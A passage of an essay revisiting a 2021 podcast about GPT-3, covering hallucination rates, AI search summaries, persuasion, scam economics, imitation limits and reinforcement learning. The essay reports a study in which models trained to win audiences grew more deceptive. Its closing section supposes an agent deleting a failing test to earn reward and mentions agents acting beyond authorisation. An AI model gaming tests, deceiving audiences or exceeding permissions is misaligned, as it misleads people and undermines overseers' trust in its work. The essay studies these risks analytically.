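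A model can also have a low hallucination rate while giving few useful answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the October list, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered most of the others. *KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions. In the same test, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama was wrong 30% of the time and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined nearly a third of the questions and Gemma hardly any.

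Nixon's idea of showing users a model's confidence is workable up to a point. *I-CALM* (2026) notes that models can state their confidence with usable calibration, although the wording of the prompt matters. But models don't reliably act on that confidence. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) asked models about things that nobody could know, such as short-term price movements, match results and whether it would rain. Some models never committed to an answer, others always did, and the more capable models weren't consistently more careful. A single instruction was enough to make them act on doubts they already had. That is encouraging for Nixon's remedy, although someone has to add the instruction.

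### Answers with sources

When Nixon recommended extractive answers, he was describing what Google did at the time. Google now puts AI Overviews at the top of many search results. Its Gemini models generate these summaries and include links that readers can check.

Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, tested Google's AI Overviews at the request of the *New York Times*. The analysis covered 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions compiled by OpenAI. GPT-5 judged whether each overview was correct, and Oumi's own model judged whether the cited passages supported every claim in it. According to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), overviews were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3.

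With Gemini 3, only 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported by the passages they cited. The Decoder reports that readers could not verify 56% of the correct answers through the links, up from 37% with Gemini 2. Combined with the accuracy figures, this means the share of overviews that were both correct and verifiable fell from about 54% to 40%, even though accuracy rose.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors, that it doesn't reflect what people search for, and that one AI was grading another. Oumi replied that Gemini's score on a corrected version of the questions is within about 3 percentage points of its score on the originals, and that people had checked a sample of its model's judgements. The sample was small, with 25 overviews in one check. Google's point about real searches is stronger, because the questions are hard by design and ordinary searches may produce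 fewer errors. Oumi's figures also probably understate how often the cited pages support the overviews, because it compared each overview with the exact passages Google cited, and a reader might find the missing facts elsewhere on the same page.

Nixon argued for extraction because it let readers see who had made a claim. A link next to a generated answer doesn't guarantee that they can, and it may lead them to trust the answer more than they should.

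### Text that competes for attention

Nixon worries mainly about text that holds attention, rather than text that is false. He expects people to use language models to produce such text, which would exploit readers' psychology against their long-run interests. Recommendation systems already do this by choosing among posts people have written. With a language model, people could generate new posts on demand and keep the ones that worked.

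El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this kind of competition. They trained models to win over simulated audiences as sellers, election candidates and social media users, and measured what else changed:

| Setting | Gain | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

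This happened even when the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The last figure means that disinformation nearly tripled, but not how common it became. It could have risen from 1% of posts to 3%, or from 20% to 58%. Real audiences may also punish lies that simulated ones let pass. But rewarding the models for attention was enough to increase disinformation without anyone asking for it, and Nixon's worry doesn't require anyone to want it either.

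Nixon wished for a browser extension that would warn him when something was going to make him angry or insecure. Researchers have since built something close to it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an extension for Chrome and Edge that changes the recommended feed on X, formerly Twitter. Each time the feed loads, the extension receives 35 posts, including five advertisements. It uses a classifier to find the political posts, then rescores and reorders them before the user sees them. As the title says, the new order affected how participants felt about the other political side. The extension moves posts instead of labelling them and handles only politics, but it works without the platform's help. That makes Nixon's filter look practical, at least for people who install one and read their feeds in a browser.

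Text can also work against readers' interests by persuading them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy questions with either an AI or a human persuader and rate their agreement before and after on a scale of 0 to 100. The strongest human group in the first experiment was 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared in advance. The debaters shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, AI raised more than three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did.

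The advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The limit changed length and speed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. It does suggest that Nixon's emphasis on emotional triggers was too narrow, because these models had instructions to persuade by providing information. A filter that detects anger would miss this kind of persuasion. But the participants had agreed to have a conversation, and the experiments don't show that people would read such long messages attentively in ordinary life.

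### Scams and spam

Greenberg asks whether spam filters will still work if a language model makes every message unique. Nixon says that his own filter works well and that researchers are developing ways to detect generated text, though he describes this as a race with the models. He also expects trust to depend more on who sent a message than on what is in it, which seems a better answer than detection. Even trained judges did only slightly better than guessing at identifying text by GPT-3, and honest businesses use language models too, so knowing that a machine wrote an email doesn't make it spam. A spammer who words every message differently can get past a filter that looks for repeated text, but still needs a trustworthy address.

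Nixon also doubts that scammers want better messages. A crude email about a Nigerian prince puts off everyone except the most gullible, and those are the people worth a scammer's time. Cormac Herley, a security researcher, made this argument in 2012. It depends on replies being expensive to handle, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each victim pays $500:

| | Crude message | Polished message |
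|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 20 | 40 |
| Profit if each reply costs $20 of a person's time | $8,000 | −$20,000 |
| Profit if a model handles each reply for $0.10 | $9,990 | $19,800 |

If a person answers the replies, the polished message loses money because the scammer wastes time on 1,960 people who never pay. If a language model answers them, the polished message earns twice as much as the crude one. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly warn that AI could relieve the shortage of human workers that has limited scams. Nixon claimed only that a better text generator wouldn't help scammers at the time, and in 2021 he may well have been right. But he was thinking of a model that writes the first email, which is less dangerous than one that carries on the whole conversation.

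### Copying and writers' jobs

Greenberg has seen GPT-3 reproduce text directly from the internet, and a user has no way of knowing when this happens. Nixon replies that people also read many documents and write their own version, so text that a model composes in new words should have similar protection. The comparison is reasonable for paraphrase but doesn't cover exact copies, as Nixon recognises. He mentions a model that generated code almost identical to code in a public repository and left out the licence. He thinks lawsuits over such cases could stop the technology, and he expects automated systems that check whether a passage comes from a particular source. Those systems would catch copied output, but they wouldn't settle whether a company may copy protected text to train a model, which is a question even if the model never repeats a sentence.

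Nixon tells writers not to be particularly worried about their jobs yet. He expects them to edit and evaluate generated drafts, and finds it hard to imagine the work being done without people for at least five years, perhaps ten. Greenberg answers that ten years isn't long for someone choosing a career, and asks whether a company whose writers get ten times as much done will need only a tenth as many. Nixon thinks better copy could make writers more valuable, but in Greenberg's example, demand for copy would have to grow tenfold to keep employment steady. Most writers could therefore lose their jobs even if people still edit the drafts. The charity experiment also suggests that the editing role is less secure than Nixon thought. Less than five years after the episode, an AI that chatted with donors without an editor raised more money than the professionals.

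## Whether learning from human text can lead to general intelligence

Towards the end of the episode, Greenberg asks Nixon what models like GPT-3 imply for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Nixon has doubts about this route to AGI. He predicts that even a model with hundreds of trillions of parameters would imitate human writing very well but struggle to improve on it.

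### The ceiling argument

A model's loss depends on what people wrote, not whether they were right. If 70% of the people who answer a question online give the same wrong answer, a model gets the lowest possible loss on that question by giving that answer a probability of 70%. Always giving the right answer would be more useful, but it would raise the model's loss. Nixon sees the same problem in any model that learns from human labels, since it also learns the labellers' mistakes.

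DeepMind trained AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, with a different objective, which was to play well. The program played against itself, and DeepMind strengthened whatever had led to wins. This method, called self-play, doesn't require anyone to know which moves are good, because the rules decide who won. The opponent also gets stronger as the program does. The first AlphaGo began by training on human games, but AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started from random play and used no human games. It won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

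Nixon thought text models would stay at about the level of the best human writing until researchers found an automatic test of quality for text, because no rule determines which of two essays wins. But he expected researchers to find methods more like self-play.

Greenberg objects that human labels can sometimes produce superhuman results, because a model smooths over individual errors and sees far more examples than anyone could in a lifetime. To illustrate the smoothing, suppose three people label a picture independently and each is right 80% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With eleven people, the majority is right 98.8% of the time.

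Errors that people share don't cancel, however. Suppose each person is right about 80% of pictures, one picture in ten fools everybody, and people's other errors are independent. The majority of three people is then right only 86.9% of the time, and adding more people can't raise that above 90%. Popular misconceptions are shared errors, so a model can't remove them by averaging over the web.

Nixon accepted that smoothing is useful, though he knew of no language model that had outperformed the best people. He also cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between a speed superintelligence, which does what a capable person can do but much faster, and a quality superintelligence, which thinks better than any person. A model that writes as well as the best authors, in enormous quantities, would be a speed superintelligence but not a quality superintelligence.

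Nixon then describes how a model can learn from its own output. The best image classifiers of the time labelled new pictures themselves, kept the labels they were confident about and trained on those. If the model is 99% confident that a picture shows a dog, the picture goes into the training data, but at 40 or 50% it stays out. Greenberg thinks this sounds circular. Nixon answers that the new pictures help the model recognise a wider range of dogs. For example, a model might recognise a dog in the snow by its face. Training on that picture teaches it what the rest of a dog looks like against snow, which helps it recognise dogs whose faces are hidden.

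Mistakes the model makes with high confidence also get into the training data, so developers have to check the model against a separate set of pictures with reliable labels. Even here, the improvement depends on a measure of success from outside the model.

### How far imitation can go

Chess is a good test of Greenberg's objection because ratings measure the skill of both the model and the players it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on records of games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating and was trained only to predict the next character of the record, without being given the rules or shown a board. The researchers rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three different levels.

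The model that learned from players rated up to 1000 and the one that learned from players rated up to 1300 both reached about 1500, but only at a very low temperature. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely output more often. At temperature T, the model raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 66%, 24% and 11%. At 0.1, the first move gets more than 99%.

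If the temperature isn't changed, a perfect imitator of many players performs only as well as their average. Zhang and colleagues prove that it can't beat the best of them. Suppose every player finds the best move half the time and their mistakes are scattered over many other moves. The imitator also finds the best move half the time. At a temperature close to zero, it plays that move every time, because it is the most common one. In effect, it takes a majority vote, as in Greenberg's argument.

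The effect has limits. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and Zhang and colleagues found that models need diverse data to gain from voting. All these ratings are far below those of strong human players. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) adds two other ways for an imitator to beat its sources. The imitator can draw on different specialists for different subjects, or combine what they know to answer questions that none of them could. But this framework doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the sources had, as AlphaGo Zero had to do. So Greenberg is right that an imitator can outperform the people it imitates, and Nixon's ceiling is too low if he means it strictly. But these experiments give no reason to expect the ceiling to rise indefinitely.

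In October 2022, Greenberg discussed a related question with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, in the Clearer Thinking episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* Sutskever imagines a model that has read a mystery novel up to the sentence where the detective names the criminal. To predict the name well, the model has to have understood a lot about the plot. Understanding is hard to measure, but next-word prediction is easy to measure, so researchers can improve a model's understanding by working on its predictions.

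Sutskever is talking about understanding, but his example also suggests a gap in Nixon's argument. The novelist knew who did it from the start, but the model has to work it out, so predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. Similarly, someone who writes "391 = 17 × 23" may have started with the two factors and multiplied them, which is easy, while a model that has read only "391 =" has to find the factors. The loss rewards a model for this ability even if the writer didn't have it, though that doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

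Sutskever himself didn't think prediction would be enough for everything. He said that if OpenAI only kept making its models bigger, they probably wouldn't beat the world chess champion unless the internet had a lot of very good chess data. He and Nixon nearly agree on this point.

### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers have since added the kind of training that Nixon thought was missing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned from tasks whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its reasoning and then a final answer. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines the reward in the standard method as 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't, so nobody has to write or judge the reasoning.

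In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that reinforcement learning could raise a model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek started with a model that had only learned to predict text, and did not first train it on worked solutions.

DeepSeek used a method called GRPO, in which the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and training makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

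That last case is behind a dispute about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. One way to investigate is to give the model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports an earlier finding that reinforcement learning often improves results with one attempt but not with many, and sometimes makes the results with many attempts worse. An example with two problems and invented numbers shows how both can happen:

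| | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | Average solved with 1 attempt | Average solved with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve problem B. If this usually happens, reinforcement learning only makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. Those solutions came from learning to predict text, so Nixon's ceiling might still apply. The test is imperfect because a model given 256 attempts will sometimes reach the right number by bad reasoning.

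*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), from October, cites other evidence for this view, including findings that models already check and correct their work before reinforcement learning, which mainly teaches them when to do so. It also cites an experiment in which starting the answer with a short cue, such as "Alright", recovered much of the gain without further training.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for the opposite view, that a model can build new abilities out of steps it can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. It will complete all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts. If training on simpler problems raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete all 20 in 36% of attempts. The training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem that it would almost certainly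 have failed 256 times in a row. This seems a good reason not to treat sharpening old abilities and gaining new ones as opposites.

The curriculum paper also argues that better-designed training can enable a model to solve problems it originally couldn't. A curriculum usually starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones, so that the model gets some right answers to learn from at each stage. But much of the research supporting this view uses artificial tasks such as Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. It is less clear how often training extends a model's abilities in ordinary mathematics or science, and *What RL Brings to Reasoning* still describes the question as open.

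AI discoveries in mathematics don't settle the question either. By early 2026, Nixon could speak of them as common knowledge. He explained them by noting that a proof is either correct or incorrect, which gives the system a clear measure to work against. That fits his argument from 2021. A discovery by a model trained against such a measure as well as on human text doesn't show whether predicting the text would have been enough, or whether the extra training would have worked without it.

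The method also depends on checkable answers, which limits where it can be used. An essay, for example, is still much harder to score than a game of Go. *SARL* (2026) calls this dependence a bottleneck, because in many fields the right answer is ambiguous and no program can verify it.

### When Nixon expects AGI

Nixon gives a mixed answer when asked in 2021 whether GPT-3 has changed his expectations about AGI. He had thought reinforcement learning was more promising because systems could improve themselves, and he thinks a shift to language might slow progress by tying it to what people have written. Language models also learn in a very different order from children, who see and hear the world before they read about it. Nixon says this is one reason DeepMind had taken little interest in them.

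On the other hand, GPT-3 was far more general than any earlier system. Programs trained by reinforcement learning were poor at transferring what they had learned to other tasks, while GPT-3 needed only a new prompt to switch tasks. Nixon also mentions the theory, associated with the philosopher Andy Clark, that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive next. If that is right, self-supervised learning may resemble the brain more than it seems. He ends by saying that general systems of this kind will arrive sooner than he had thought.

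Nixon now says that "we got AGI". In Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, a podcast interview with the physicist Steve Hsu published in February 2026, he dates it to June 2022, when he first used Claude. His standard is lower than matching people at most intellectual tasks. Earlier systems needed separate training for each task, and he considers a model generally intelligent if it can attempt more or less anything. GPT-3 could arguably do that in 2021, as he said at the time, so his claim reflects his definition more than a change in the technology.

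His view of AI's limits has changed much less. He told Manifold that AI is already a speed superintelligence, able to write 500 books in five minutes, but that it makes basic mistakes and can't do what a theoretical physicist does. He still expects limits on the quality of its work, and doubts that systems will improve themselves as quickly as people worried about AI catastrophe believe. He has built a book generator that makes him, by his own count, the "meta author" of 10,000 books. He isn't very impressed by this, because there were already more books than he could read and he wants better ones.

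His company, Infinity, follows from the same reasoning. It builds AI systems that propose research ideas, write the code to test them and keep those that score well. Nixon says that once there is a measure of success, a system can train against it, and he hopes to extend this to the aerodynamics of planes and the design of antibodies that bind to a patient's tumour. On another podcast, NET Society, he argues that AI systems already produce plenty of new ideas and that the hard part is evaluating them. This approach has the same weakness as his 2021 argument, since a measure can leave out something important. An antibody that binds perfectly to a tumour is no use if it is toxic, so the measure has to include toxicity.

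### Controlling what a model does

In his last question to Nixon, Greenberg asks whether this is a desirable way to build AGI, given how hard GPT-3 is to control. The same prompt can produce very different replies, and Greenberg had often needed a second try. Nixon proposes using a second model to curate the replies. The language model might generate 50 replies, the second model would pick the best three, and developers would then retrain the language model on those three. They could train the second model on records of which replies people accept and reject.

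OpenAI had already done something similar. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues had people compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and they trained a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each summary a score r, and the probability that a person prefers summary A to summary B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A scores one point higher, it is 73%. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write high-scoring summaries, whereas Nixon would retrain it on the best examples. Long Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022, using a wide range of instructions. People preferred replies from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large.

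People preferred the summaries by Stiennon's model to those written by the posts' own authors. This is possible because recognising a good summary is often easier than writing one. Human judgement still sets a limit, as Nixon says of labels, but that limit can be higher than the one set by human writing. A reward model also only approximates human judgement. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard for its score, the score kept rising while people liked the summaries less.

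Nixon's other proposals are filters and prompts. A filter is a classifier that blocks replies that are, for example, offensive or explicit, and a prompt can instruct the model to respect human values. Both act on a finished model. Nixon acknowledges that developers now have less control over what a model learns. They used to assemble a training set for one task, so they had a good idea of what the model would learn. Now they combine huge numbers of web pages, books and papers, and can't easily have the model learn about one topic but not another. He expects future systems to find new training data online by themselves, so people would know even less about what those systems can do.

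In the 2026 interview, he complains that the word "alignment" has changed meaning. It used to mean keeping a system in line with human interests while it acted independently and improved itself, but people now often use it to mean training on human ratings. The difference matters for his own proposals because the episode covers only control over what a model writes. It doesn't cover AI agents, which use a language model to run programs, send messages or change files, and may do things nobody authorised.

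An objective measure can take a model past human examples, as Nixon argued, but it can also reward the model for methods that people would not approve of. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a program that fails a test. The agent could repair the program or delete the test. If the reward in training depends only on whether any tests still fail, both earn the same reward. A filter for offensive text would not block either one.

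Nixon's research at Google Brain comes closer to addressing this problem than anything he proposes in the episode. He told Manifold that he worked on measuring a model's uncertainty partly because a system may behave unpredictably in situations unlike those it was trained on. An agent that recognised such a situation could stop and ask for permission. But it would also have to act on its uncertainty, and current models often don't do that even when they only have to answer a question.
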